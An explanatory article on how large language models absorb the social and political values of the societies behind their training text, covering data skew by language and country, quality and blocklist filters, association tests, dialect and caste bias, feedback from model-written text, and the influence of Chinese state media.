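# How AI language models absorb the social and political values of the societies that make them

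## What it means for a model to inherit a society's values

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the web, and the company that builds it then trains it further to answer questions and follow instructions. ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok all run on such models. Because people wrote the text and chose how to train on it, researchers began asking, some time before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, whether the models also pick up the values of the society around them. Those values include its politics, its idea of which groups matter, and its sense of what people shouldn't say in public.

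The claim that they do, the inheritance argument, holds that a model takes on the norms of the society that produced its data. It leans on the notion of social structure, the lasting arrangement of power, wealth, status and institutions that decides, among other things, who writes and who is read. Step by step it runs:

1. People's writing carries their norms.
2. Social structure decides whose writing is plentiful.
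3. Training leads a model to reproduce what is plentiful in its text.
4. A model's outputs, and its refusals, therefore carry the norms of the people whose writing is plentiful.

Steps 1 to 3 can be tested empirically. Step 4 should follow from them, and whether it does can also be tested. These steps don't show that the norms are bad, which would require a separate moral argument.

The premise that texts reflect their authors' positions probably holds for text in bulk, but much less well for any one writer. *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the world's text mixes fiction, lies, hate speech and poetry, and that a training collection picks up the positions expressed in its texts, which may differ from those of their authors. For example, a novelist who writes a convincing bigot produces bigoted text, whatever the novelist believes.

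During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The training software then adjusts the model to lower a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Averaged over the whole collection of text, this penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If 70 of every 100 comparable passages continue one way and 30 another, the penalty is lowest when the model assigns them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The model learns norms in the same way as spelling. It also learns the minority view, which a suitable prompt will bring out. But a chatbot that always picks the most likely continuation will give the majority view every time, which exaggerates how common that view is in the text.

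Some of the evidence supports this. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026), a study that uses models to reconstruct how people vote from their demographic profiles, lists findings that word representations learned from text absorb human prejudices, and that political perspective corresponds to roughly straight-line directions in a model's internal activity. It also notes that users can steer most chatbots to any region of the political spectrum. The inheritance argument requires a model to lean towards one position, which does not follow from its ability to represent all of them.

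Refusals fit the argument least well. A taboo appears in a society's writing mainly as gaps, which would more naturally leave a model ignorant or vague than make it say that it cannot discuss the subject. Models usually learn to say this from example answers that a developer supplied later. To cover refusals, the argument must also assume that the people who write and approve those examples act on their society's norms or laws.

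### From biased software to language models

*Bias in Computer Systems*, a 1996 paper by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, describes software that systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others, and sorts this bias by its source. Preexisting bias comes from society, as when a loan program marks down applicants from poor neighbourhoods because lenders have always done so. Technical bias comes from the way engineers built the system. If a program lines up waiting aircraft alphabetically by airline, for example, the same companies keep taking off first. Emergent bias arises in use, as when a cash machine with long written instructions works well until a bank installs it where many customers cannot read. The argument that language models inherit a society's values is about preexisting bias, except that no engineer has to write the prejudice into a rule.

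Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to language models in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They argued that even a very large sample of the web does not necessarily represent humanity, because every step from the writing of the text to its inclusion in the training set favours people who already hold the dominant view.

Internet access is uneven, so internet text over-represents the young and people in developed countries. OpenAI built the training set for GPT-2, an early model, from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey had found that 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Surveys have found that 8.8 to 15% of Wikipedia's contributors are women or girls. Moderation also drives some people away. Bender and colleagues cite cases in which Twitter suspended people who had received death threats but left up the accounts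 that sent them. Crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, are less likely to find blogs with few incoming links, such as those where older people write about ageism. Developers then filter the collected pages. For GPT-3, OpenAI kept the pages most similar to the Reddit-linked ones, to Wikipedia and to a set of books. Another widely used collection dropped any page containing one of about 400 listed words, most of them related to sex, and so lost text from sites that LGBTQ people had built for themselves.

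Bender and colleagues also described what they called "value-lock". Social movements change what a society finds acceptable, partly by changing its language, but a model trained on older text keeps the older norms until someone pays to retrain it.

The paper is strongest on who gets to write and weaker on how skewed text leads to skewed answers. For the latter, it relied on tests of models such as BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3, which had little training beyond pretraining, and it acknowledged that nobody had measured what else GPT-3's filter removed. Today's chatbots get much more training after pretraining, which could weaken, strengthen or reverse a slant in the text before users see it.

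### How a chat model is built

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, describes AI development as a series of stages. A society's values can enter a model at each one.

Before pretraining, developers collect, clean and filter the text. Values most obviously enter through the people who wrote it, but the selection matters too. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of openly released models, describes choosing the mix of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific literature by predicted benchmark scores, which led to a web-heavy mix. Choosing the mix for its scores also determines how much weight different people's writing gets in training. Pretraining on the chosen text produces a base model.

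A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), which documents a model for Indian languages, describes the next step, supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. This step teaches the model to follow a request, keep up a conversation, and reply in the language and script the user asked for. Whoever writes the examples also decides, on purpose or not, which questions deserve a straight answer, which deserve a warning, and which the model should decline.

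In preference training, people or other models rate answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones that scored higher. The raters' tastes and the written guidelines they follow therefore influence the model. *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse* (2026) warns of guidelines rooted in a single political culture, and cites work on Arabic hate speech in which labels calibrated for one cultural setting produced systematic disagreement over text in other dialects. Some later training rewards only answers that a machine can check, such as those in mathematics or code, so politics has less influence on it.

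Post-training consists of supervised fine-tuning, preference training and any stages that follow, and it produces a chat model. The full training sequence can be longer. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists pretraining, mid-training, an extension to longer texts, supervised fine-tuning, a form of preference training called DPO, and reinforcement learning. The model's developers released a copy from every stage, so outsiders can look for the stage at which a lean appears. Most companies that run the big chatbots do not release such copies.

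Two more layers, the system prompt and filters, sit outside the model. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the company places before the user's conversation. It may set a persona, a tone or a policy on political subjects, and the company can change it quickly without retraining the model. According to Murray-Rust and colleagues, most platforms keep their system prompts secret and tell the model to conceal them. Filters are separate programs that inspect what goes into or comes out of the model and block some of it. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 scores about as well as Claude Mythos 5 except in areas where Fable's safety filters trigger. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the versions that followed, describes the pair as one model, with filters added to Fable. In its documentation for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic also mentions a "helpful-only" version that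 exists during training and has no safeguards.

All this makes a refusal harder to interpret. It may come from the example answers, the raters, the system prompt or a filter, and only the first two shape the model itself. A researcher who tests a chatbot through its website is testing the model, system prompt and filters together. Downloading the model and running it locally removes the company's system prompt and filters, so the same question may well get a different answer.

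### Three routes from society to model

Values could enter a model in three ways, which writers on this subject often conflate. The model could absorb them from text without anyone planning it, as Bender and colleagues described. The developer could introduce them through its choices of examples, raters, rules and prompts. A government could also require them. All three could shape a single answer, but each would leave different traces if it were the main cause.

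If text were the main cause, the lean should already appear in the base model. It should also vary with the language of the training text and with who writes about the topic, and rival companies that train on similar web text should produce models with similar leans. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) found such a similarity when GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok divided up social budgets for Spain and Germany. All four distorted the structure of European welfare spending in the same systematic way. The study concludes that the distortion originates in the training data, which is plausible but not proven by the result. Developers also borrow one another's post-training methods, and some train their models on the outputs of a competitor's, a practice called distillation. Either practice could give all four models the same lean, even if web text were not the cause.

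If developers' choices were the main cause, the lean should appear or change between the base model and the chat model, and models from companies that train on similar text should differ. A model's answers should also change when its company revises its guidelines. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, found the base-to-chat shift in a test about rival countries, where post-training moved six of seven models in the direction one would expect from the developer's home country. Their finding contrasts with older research that traces political lean to the pretraining text.

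A government's requirements should have more sharply defined effects, which cluster on the subjects that a law or regulator names, start around the date the rule took effect, and appear in the models of every company under that jurisdiction, however different their data and methods. A company might offer a less restricted version abroad. Democracies can impose such requirements too. In July 2025 the White House mandated "ideologically neutral" AI for government contractors, and *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI companies reacted by tuning their models against various tests of neutrality.

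That example also shows why the routes are hard to distinguish from the outside. The order came from a government, but it reached the models through developers' decisions, so someone who examined only the models would see the effects of post-training. Researchers need dates, legal texts and comparisons with companies elsewhere to determine whether developers were complying with the order or following their own preferences. Governments can also act much earlier, by controlling the news that later becomes training text, in which case their influence would look exactly like unplanned inheritance.

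*Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026), a doctoral thesis, questions the one-way picture and describes a loop in which models, people and institutions keep shaping one another's values. Training data already provides an example. About 10 trillion tokens of the pretraining text in *K2-Horizon* are synthetic, meaning that software generated them. To the extent that earlier language models generated this text, a new model gets some of its norms second-hand, from models whose own training had already filtered them. The inheritance argument can still apply, but "the society that produced the data" then includes other companies' chatbots, which makes it harder to say which society that is.

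### Three meanings of "bias"

Researchers can agree about a model's answers and still disagree about whether it is biased. Bias means a departure from some standard, so the word always carries an implied "relative to", as Murray-Rust and colleagues point out. They cite a review of 189 papers on bias in AI in which 82% gave no working definition. They propose dropping the word for open-ended uses of language models, where nothing external supplies a standard, and asking instead what position a model's answers reflect. For political questions, it is enough to name the standard each time, and three standards are in common use.

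One is the facts. An answer is biased in this sense if it leans away from what the evidence supports.

A researcher can also compare a model's answers with the views of a population, as measured by a survey or a vote. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) compares American results from ChatGPT, Copilot and four search engines with media consumption, pre-election polls and the 2020 election result. A system could be close to one of these measures and far from another, so the conclusion depends on which one the researcher uses.

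Even-handedness between sides has no agreed measure. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), a comparison of the two online encyclopedias, adapts Wikipedia's rule on neutrality: articles should present significant viewpoints fairly and in proportion, take no side, keep facts apart from opinions, and not inflate fringe views. Stray and colleagues instead define neutrality by people's reactions. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the approval that an answer gets from the two sides of an issue. They discard any answer if another gets more approval from one side and no less from the other, then choose the remaining answer with the smallest gap, |*s*₁ − *s*₂|. They had 7,434 Americans rate answers on 20 divisive issues. The type of answer that won most often gave each side a short paragraph, and approval of such answers differed between the sides by less than 5% on average. Public opinion in a country can itself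 favor one side, and they note that existing studies compare models with the distribution of public opinion without arguing that this distribution is neutral.

These standards conflict over whether responses should vary. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, observes that variation counts as error when a question has a correct answer, but sameness counts as failure when the goal is to represent people and their values fairly.

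Suppose 60% of a country's people would answer yes to the question "Should the government tax carbon emissions to slow climate change?" A model that always replies "Yes, emissions from burning fuel are warming the planet and a tax would reduce them" is accurate but not even-handed, and it doesn't match the population because it never gives the view of the other 40%. A model that says yes in 60 runs out of 100 and no in the other 40 matches the population, but each user still gets a one-sided reply. A third model might give each side a courteous paragraph and add that scientists are evenly split on whether emissions warm the planet. That claim is false, and the answer would also fail the Wikipedia-style rule because it inflates a fringe view. Both sides might still approve of it, so it could do well on the measure of Stray and colleagues, which depends only on approval. They chose policy questions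 such as carbon taxes over factual ones such as whether the climate is changing, because they hold that a definition of neutrality has to cope with differences in values that cannot be resolved, not only with disputes of fact. A fourth model could state the warming plainly, set out the case for and against the tax, and give no verdict. That answer does well on accuracy and balance, but a survey-style test that accepts only yes or no cannot score it.

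## How social inequality enters through the training text

Pretraining pulls a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its text, because it lowers the average penalty per token. For a text of *T* tokens, *x*₁ to *x*ₜ with *t* = *T*, that average, called the loss, is

*L* = −(1/*T*) Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given": the model predicts each token from the ones before it.

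Suppose 100 texts contain the words "After the wedding, the couple moved into". In 80 of them the next words are "their own flat", and in 20 they are "his parents' house". If the model gives "their" a probability of *q* and "his" the remaining 1 − *q*, its average penalty on that word is

*L*(*q*) = −0.8 log *q* − 0.2 log(1 − *q*).

The slope of this curve is −0.8/*q* + 0.2/(1 − *q*), which equals zero at *q* = 0.8. With natural logarithms, the penalty there is 0.50. It would be 0.69 for a model that treated the two endings as equally likely, and 0.93 for one that gave the majority ending a 99% probability. Training therefore heavily penalizes a model for nearly ruling out the minority ending.

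Even a chatbot that does not always pick the most likely word can overrepresent the majority. Many chatbots choose words at a "temperature" below 1, which makes likely words even more likely. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, which turns an 80–20 split between two words into roughly 94–6.

Training loss is calculated over tokens, so it weights people by how much they write, and a model's default answers favour countries that publish more. Suppose 100 training texts each describe a couple, with 75 texts from country A and 25 from country B, which has the same population. The couple gets their own flat in 72 of A's texts and 8 of B's. If a prompt gives no hint of the country, the best prediction is an 80% chance that the couple gets their own flat, although the average across the two populations would be 64%. If the prompt mentions a city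 in B, the best prediction drops to 32%, but the model has only 25 texts from which to learn this, so it learns B's pattern less well than A's.

### Who writes the web

About 6.3 billion people, 76% of the world's population, use the internet in 2026, according to ITU, the UN's agency for digital technologies (2026). The share is 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones, and 82% in cities and 63% in rural areas. The gap between men (79%) and women (74%) is much smaller, so access alone can't explain why men write most of Wikipedia and Reddit, as Bender and colleagues described. That imbalance has more to do with who posts once they are online.

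Languages do not appear on the web in proportion to their number of speakers. English was the language of 49.5% of websites in August 2026, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026), although less than a fifth of the world's people speak it. Spanish had 6.0% and German 5.9%, even though Spanish has several times as many speakers. These figures are only a rough guide to what a model is trained on, because some websites hold far more text than others. Common Crawl, the non-profit web archive that is the source of most open training collections, acknowledges that its data has always leaned towards English. Since December 2024 it has invited speakers of other languages to submit web addresses for it to collect.

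Even a count by language doesn't show which countries the text comes from, because Nigerians, Indians and Americans all write in English. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) tried to assign a country to each of the 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two large open collections. They used only web addresses, such as those ending in .uk, and could place 25.6% of the documents. The largest group they identified was British English, with 1.33 billion documents, probably because American sites mostly use .com, which belongs to no country. Chichewa has millions of speakers, but they could trace only 546 documents in the language to Malawi.

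People in countries that share a language also write about different things. Al Ghussin and colleagues sorted the text into 14 cultural categories and compared the mixes, using a distance that is zero when two mixes are identical. The distance was 0.071 between Indian and American English and 0.079 between Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Random halves of one country's text usually differed by less than 0.002. The category labels are unreliable, since the automatic labels agreed with human ones only 22.4% of the time. For a third of the country-language groups, more than half the documents came from a single site, so some of the apparent national differences may be differences between websites.

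A country can have many English speakers but supply little of the English text in a training collection. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examines C4, an older collection of 365 million English documents that Google researchers made from a single Common Crawl snapshot of April 2019. In a sample of 175,000 pages, 51.3% were on servers in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, the Philippines 0.1%, Pakistan 0.06% and Nigeria 0.03%, despite their tens of millions of English speakers. Many sites in poorer countries rent servers abroad, so these figures exaggerate the gap, perhaps by a lot.

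Much of what gets published depends on money. The site that contributed the most text to C4 was Google's patent database, which holds documents that companies pay lawyers to write. News organisations dominate OpenWebText, a copy of the collection of Reddit-linked pages that OpenAI built for GPT-2. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) reports that its top sources are the BBC, the *Guardian*, the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*, and that 1% of its sites supply 75% of its documents. The paper also notes that in 2018 racial minorities made up 37% of the American population but 17% of newsroom staff and 13% of newsroom leaders. Low starting pay in journalism also keeps out people who can't afford to live on it. In some countries, the government scripts or selects the news.

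Publishers can also ask AI companies not to crawl their sites, usually through robots.txt, a file that lists the crawlers they want to keep out. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) audited 14,000 web domains for *Consent in Crisis* and found that these requests spread quickly between 2023 and 2024. By the end of that period, they fully covered about 5% of the text in C4 and over 28% of the text from its most important and best-maintained sources.

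*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found that 60% of reputable news sites blocked at least one AI crawler in their robots.txt files, compared with 9.1% of sites known for misinformation. A developer that obeys these files and buys no licences would therefore train on a worse sample of the news than news readers see. It is hard to tell how much this affects the big chatbots, because crawlers can ignore robots.txt, companies have signed licensing deals with many publishers, and older copies of the articles remain in circulation.

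### What the filters remove

Most web pages are useless for training because they contain menus, adverts, spam and duplicated legal notices, so developers have to filter them out. For GPT-3, OpenAI used a classifier, a program trained to tell examples of "good" text from a random sample of the web, and filtered pages by their similarity to the good examples.

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt that filter from OpenAI's description. They trained a classifier to distinguish good examples, 80 million words each from Wikipedia, a book collection and OpenWebText, from 240 million words of ordinary web pages. It was right 91.7% of the time. They ran it on 910,000 articles from the student newspapers of 1,410 American high schools, dated 2010 to 2019. School newspapers suit the purpose because they are all the same kind of writing and each can be linked to census data by postcode.

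Articles from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas got higher scores. A regression on 968 of the schools estimated the effect of each factor with the others held fixed. An increase of 14 percentage points in the urban share of the county's population went with a one-point increase in average score. So did an increase of 17 percentage points in the share of adults with degrees, a doubling of house prices, or a quadrupling of enrollment.

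Each of those effects is small, but they add up. By these estimates, a school in an entirely urban county where 70% of adults have degrees and houses cost $800,000 would score about 13 points above one in an entirely rural county where those figures are 20% and $100,000. But the regression explained only 14% of the variation between schools, and public schools scored 1.5 points higher than private ones, which privilege alone doesn't explain.

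Subject and style had larger effects. Opinion pieces about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5. The classifier gave similar scores to news outlets with good and bad records for accuracy, and low scores to much Pulitzer-winning poetry and drama. It measured how closely writing resembled news and encyclopedias, and students with more resources write more like those sources.

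C4 went through the cruder filter that Bender and colleagues criticised, which dropped any page containing a listed word. The list was originally meant to keep a search engine from suggesting obscenities. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the collection without this filter to see what it had removed. It had dropped 8% of the documents (30 million of 395 million) but 21% of the tokens (42 billion of 198 billion), because long documents were more likely to contain a listed word.

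"Documenting Large Webtext Corpora" (2021) examined web pages that a banned-word filter had removed from C4, a dataset used to train language models. The researchers grouped a sample of 100,000 removed pages by subject, and only 31% were in mainly sexual groups. Others dealt with medicine, science, law and politics. Among identity terms, words for sexual orientations were the most associated with removal. When the researchers read a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", they judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be neither offensive nor sexual.

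Researchers estimated whose English the list removed by using a model that infers dialect from word choice. Other researchers had built the model from 60 million tweets with known locations and data on the ethnic make-up of those places. The list removed 42% of the documents that the model classed as African American English, 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English and 6.2% of those classed as White-aligned English. The model may misclassify web pages because it was trained on tweets, but the gap is very large.

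The blocklist explains only a little of the scarcity of African American English in C4. Only 0.07% of the final documents were classified as African American English, and restoring everything the list removed would raise the share to roughly 0.11%. Nearly all of the shortage arose earlier, in what people publish on websites, what crawlers find and what the other cleaning steps keep.

Newer filters tend to rate the content of a page. To build FineWeb-Edu, a popular collection, researchers at Hugging Face had the language model Llama 3 score pages for educational value, then trained a small model to copy its scores and ran that on the rest (*Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering*, 2025). Another method scores professionalism, readability, reasoning and cleanliness separately. The approach has spread to other languages. *Building High-Quality Datasets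 for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) describes translating FineWeb's instructions into Portuguese and using GPT-4o to do the scoring. *Apertus* (2025), a report on an openly documented multilingual model, lists three collections filtered in this general way, along with classifiers that score toxicity in nine languages.

These filters classify pages by meaning, so they no longer have to remove a medical page because of one word. They also make the definition of good text more uniform. A first-person account of a wedding in rural Brazil may have little educational value as an American prompt defines it, but a model would learn how people there live from exactly this kind of text.

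*AboutMe* (2024) ran ten training-data filters on websites whose owners had described themselves. It found that some "quality" filters mostly selected by topic, and that some tools for detecting English missed English from certain parts of the world. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, also warns that standard filtering removes minority dialects and languages with little text online, partly because programs often misidentify them.

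Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four pretraining filters, including the C4 word list, on sentences that mention people's gender or origin. The word list flagged 76.8% of sentences with transgender mentions, against 48.5% of those with cisgender mentions, and 99.3% of those about Central Americans. These figures are less alarming than they look, because the test included only sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged. Two of the other filters flagged only 8.1% and 0.4% of the sentences about Central Americans, so the word list had to account for nearly all the rest. The figures indicate which filters flag a group's sentences, but not how often filtering removes a typical sentence about that group.

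Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students to review 500 sentences, and the students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, which probably raised that percentage.

### How hierarchy becomes association

A society's ranking of groups affects what people write about those groups, as well as who does the writing. If most of the engineers mentioned in a collection of text are men, "engineer" will often appear near "he", and a system trained on that text will associate the two words even if no sentence in it claims that women make bad engineers.

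Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) devised a test for such connections in *Semantics Derived Automatically from Language Corpora Contain Human-like Biases*. They applied it to word embeddings, which represent each word as a long list of numbers so that words from similar contexts get similar lists. The cosine of the angle between two lists measures the similarity, with 1 for lists that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The test takes two sets of target words, *X* and *Y*, and two sets of attribute words, *A* and *B*. For each target word *w* it computes

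*s*(*w*) = mean cosine of *w* with the words in *A* − mean cosine of *w* with the words in *B*

and then an effect size,

*d* = (mean of *s* over *X* − mean of *s* over *Y*) / standard deviation of *s* over all the target words.

Here is an invented example in which *X* is "engineer" and "pilot", *Y* is "nurse" and "librarian", *A* is "he" and "man", and *B* is "she" and "woman":

| Word | Mean cosine with *A* | Mean cosine with *B* | *s* |
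|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| pilot | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| nurse | 0.22 | 0.42 | −0.20 |
| librarian | 0.24 | 0.36 | −0.12 |

The mean of *s* is 0.12 for the *X* words and −0.16 for the *Y* words, a difference of 0.28. The standard deviation of the four values is 0.167, so *d* is about 1.7. An effect of zero would mean that the two pairs of jobs were equally close to the male words.

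Caliskan and colleagues studied word embeddings trained on 840 billion tokens from Common Crawl. Flowers were closer than insects to pleasant words, a harmless association with an effect size of 1.50. Names common among white Americans were closer to pleasant words than names common among Black Americans, with an effect size of 1.41. Across 50 occupations, a job's closeness to female words had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in it, so the job associations reflect a fact about the American labour market. The result for names has no comparable fact behind it, but it matches what psychologists find when they test people for implicit prejudice.

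Dodge and colleagues tried to trace an association in a model to its training text. They put about 294,000 questions to a model trained on C4. Each question offered two ethnicities and asked, for example, which of two women was a bad driver, without giving any relevant information. "Jewish" was among the ethnicities the model most often matched with favourable descriptions, and "Arab" was among those it matched least often. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, against 65.7% for "Arab". The gap shrank to 4.5 points in *New York Times* articles and vanished in those from Al Jazeera, so choosing different sources would change the association in the text. It might not change the model, however, as the researchers say they did not show a causal link.

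Chatbots have much more training than word embeddings, and most will decline to rank ethnic groups. In *Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted the association test for chatbots. They asked eight chat models to pair names or group labels with words from two lists, and found stereotyped pairings for race, gender, religion and health, even though the same models mostly gave unprejudiced answers to direct questions. The models tested included GPT-4 and others of its generation, which are much less advanced than the models of late 2026.

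#### Dialect and race

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) found a sharper split of this kind in *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions about People Based on Their Dialect*. They took tweets in African American English, paired many with standard American English versions with the same meaning, and never mentioned race. They put each text into a sentence such as "A person who says … tends to be" and measured the probability a model gave to each adjective in a list. Psychologists had used the same adjectives since 1933 to record what Americans thought of ethnic groups.

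The models tested linked African American English to words such as "lazy" and "dirty". Their associations were more negative than any researchers had recorded from human participants, and were closest to those recorded in the 1930s. But when prompts explicitly mentioned Black people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced mostly favourable adjectives.

The dialect also changed the models' decisions. They matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, they convicted 68.7% of the speakers of African American English and 62.1% of the speakers of standard English. When the crime was murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for speakers of African American English and 22.8% for speakers of standard English.

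Post-training seems to have produced the split. GPT-3.5, which was trained on human ratings, was much more favourable than the unrated GPT-3 to Black people when they were explicitly named, but no more favourable to the dialect. This is probably because raters notice and mark down openly racist sentences, while few training examples would have involved judging someone by their grammar. The two models differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive. Another possibility is that models are biased against all non-standard writing. Hofmann and colleagues tested this with Appalachian and Indian English, which drew some of the same associations, but weaker ones.

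Newer models show the effect in German too. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) found negative associations with dialect speakers in every model they tested, and these carried over into the models' decisions. The models showed even more bias when the prompt explicitly called someone a dialect speaker. That fits the explanation from post-training, because raters who watch for racism probably don't also watch for contempt towards dialect speakers.

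#### Caste

American developers have given much less attention to caste, the hereditary ranking of groups in Indian society, than to race. Khandelwal, Tonneau and colleagues (2023) built a test, *Indian-BhED*, from pairs of sentences in which one fits a stereotype and the other reverses it. On caste, the GPT-2 and GPT-3.5 models favored the stereotyped sentence in 63 to 79% of cases, while an unbiased model would do so in about 50%. Most of the models they tested favored stereotypes more often on caste and religion than on the Western categories of race and gender.

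The problem persisted in later models. In 2025, *MIT Technology Review*'s *OpenAI Is Huge in India* reported a test of GPT-5 on 105 of the sentences, each with a blank to fill. The model chose the stereotyped answer in 80, for instance by making the clever man a Brahmin, from the top of the hierarchy, and the sewage cleaner a Dalit, from the bottom. The older GPT-4o had declined to complete 42% of the sentences, while GPT-5 almost never declined, so some of the apparent worsening may come from fewer refusals rather than a stronger underlying association. The test is also artificial, because it forces a choice that few users would ask for.

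Free writing gives a fairer picture. In *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, Seth, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 7,200 stories about births, weddings and funerals in India and compared the characters with the census. Hindus and upper castes appeared far more often than their share of the population, and repeated requests for variety helped only a little and unevenly. The researchers concluded that the skew was probably greater than that of the training text. A model that picks likely words will exaggerate a skew in this way, as in the example above, where a temperature of 0.5 turned 80% into 94%.

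The training text was skewed before any model learned from it. Oxfam India and the news site Newslaundry found in *Who Tells Our Stories Matters* (2022) that upper-caste journalists held close to 90% of the leading posts in the Indian newsrooms surveyed.

### When model-written text returns to the training set

A model's output can end up on the web, where a crawler collects it for the next model. This began before chatbots. Dodge and colleagues found that more than a tenth of the patents in the C4 dataset came from offices that require a language other than English, and Google's software had translated many of these into English. In smaller languages, machine-translated text can be most of what exists. Al Ghussin and colleagues identified 83 country-language groups whose documents all came from one website, typically a multilingual portal or a site full of machine translations.

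In the wedding example, human texts mention the couple's own flat 80% of the time, and a chatbot at a temperature of 0.5 mentions it 94% of the time. If the next training set were half human text and half text from that chatbot, the share would rise to 87%. If each later set were also half new human text and half text from the latest chatbot, the share would level off at about 89%. If chatbot text replaced human text entirely, the share would pass 99% after two rounds, and the parents' house would almost disappear.

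In *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of models, each on the previous model's output, and rare content disappeared first. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) kept the original human text and added the generated text to it, and the models did not collapse. The second set-up is closer to reality because older human text remains on the web.

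Training on generated text may distort a model's values more easily than its general quality. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, repeatedly trained GPT-2 on its own continuations of American political news. Its output moved further to the right with each round, even when they mixed in enough real text to keep its quality from collapsing. GPT-2 is a tiny model from 2019, and developers now select generated text with some care, so the result shows that entrenchment can happen but gives little indication of how strong it is in current chatbots.

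Some of the conditions for language models to pass their habits on to later models are in place. Dhingra cites work in which separately trained models gave similar answers to open-ended questions, and other work in which people who wrote essays with a chat model's help produced less varied essays than those who used a base model. Text that passes as human may therefore already carry some of a model's habits, and no filter for machine-written pages would catch it. Filters like the one behind FineWeb-Edu also let models influence later ones, because they use a language model's ratings to select the human writing that the next model learns from.

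There is no direct evidence from the big chatbots. To get it, researchers would need successive training sets from one company, with the AI-generated text marked, and a way to separate that text's effect from the effects of all the changes in post-training between versions.

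## How control of the news reaches a model's answers

A government that controls its country's press also controls some of the text that language models learn from, even if it has no power over the companies that build them. If every newspaper must print the official account of a party congress and nobody may publish a critical one, a crawler looking for pages about the congress will find mostly the official account. A model trained on those pages could then repeat that account to a reader who doesn't know where it came from.

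The main test of this idea is *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature* in May 2026. Waight, Yang and colleagues carried out six studies, five about China and the last about 37 other countries. They write that no single study is decisive, but that influence from state media is the explanation that best fits all six.

### Official wording in Chinese web text

The researchers use the term "state-coordinated media" for news text that a government scripts or selects, whoever publishes it. They avoid "propaganda" because people also use that word to attack media they dislike. They had two collections of state-coordinated media from China. One held 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to scripts from the central government. Both party and commercial newspapers had printed them. The other held 198,872 articles from Xuexi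 Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought and carries approved news.

They searched for this text among the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training collection based on Common Crawl. To compare two documents, they counted every sequence of five consecutive words in each and took the cosine of the two lists of counts, the same measure that Caliskan and colleagues used for word embeddings:

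similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

where **a** and **b** are the two lists. Suppose a web page and a news article each have 504 words, and therefore 500 five-word sequences, with no repeats. If the page copies a passage of 104 words from the article, they share 100 sequences and their similarity is 100/500, or 0.2. The researchers set the threshold for a match at that level. Two assistants checked a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One thought that 86% of them showed copying, from each other or from a common source, and the other thought 95% did.

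About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, matched state-coordinated text. By the same method, only 0.13% matched Chinese Wikipedia. The paper also gives a ratio of 41 to 1 between state-coordinated text and Wikipedia, but that ratio counts only pages on Wikipedia's own site and leaves out copies on other sites. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, between 3.3% and 24% matched state-coordinated text, depending on the keyword, while documents about football or the weather matched at about the average rate.

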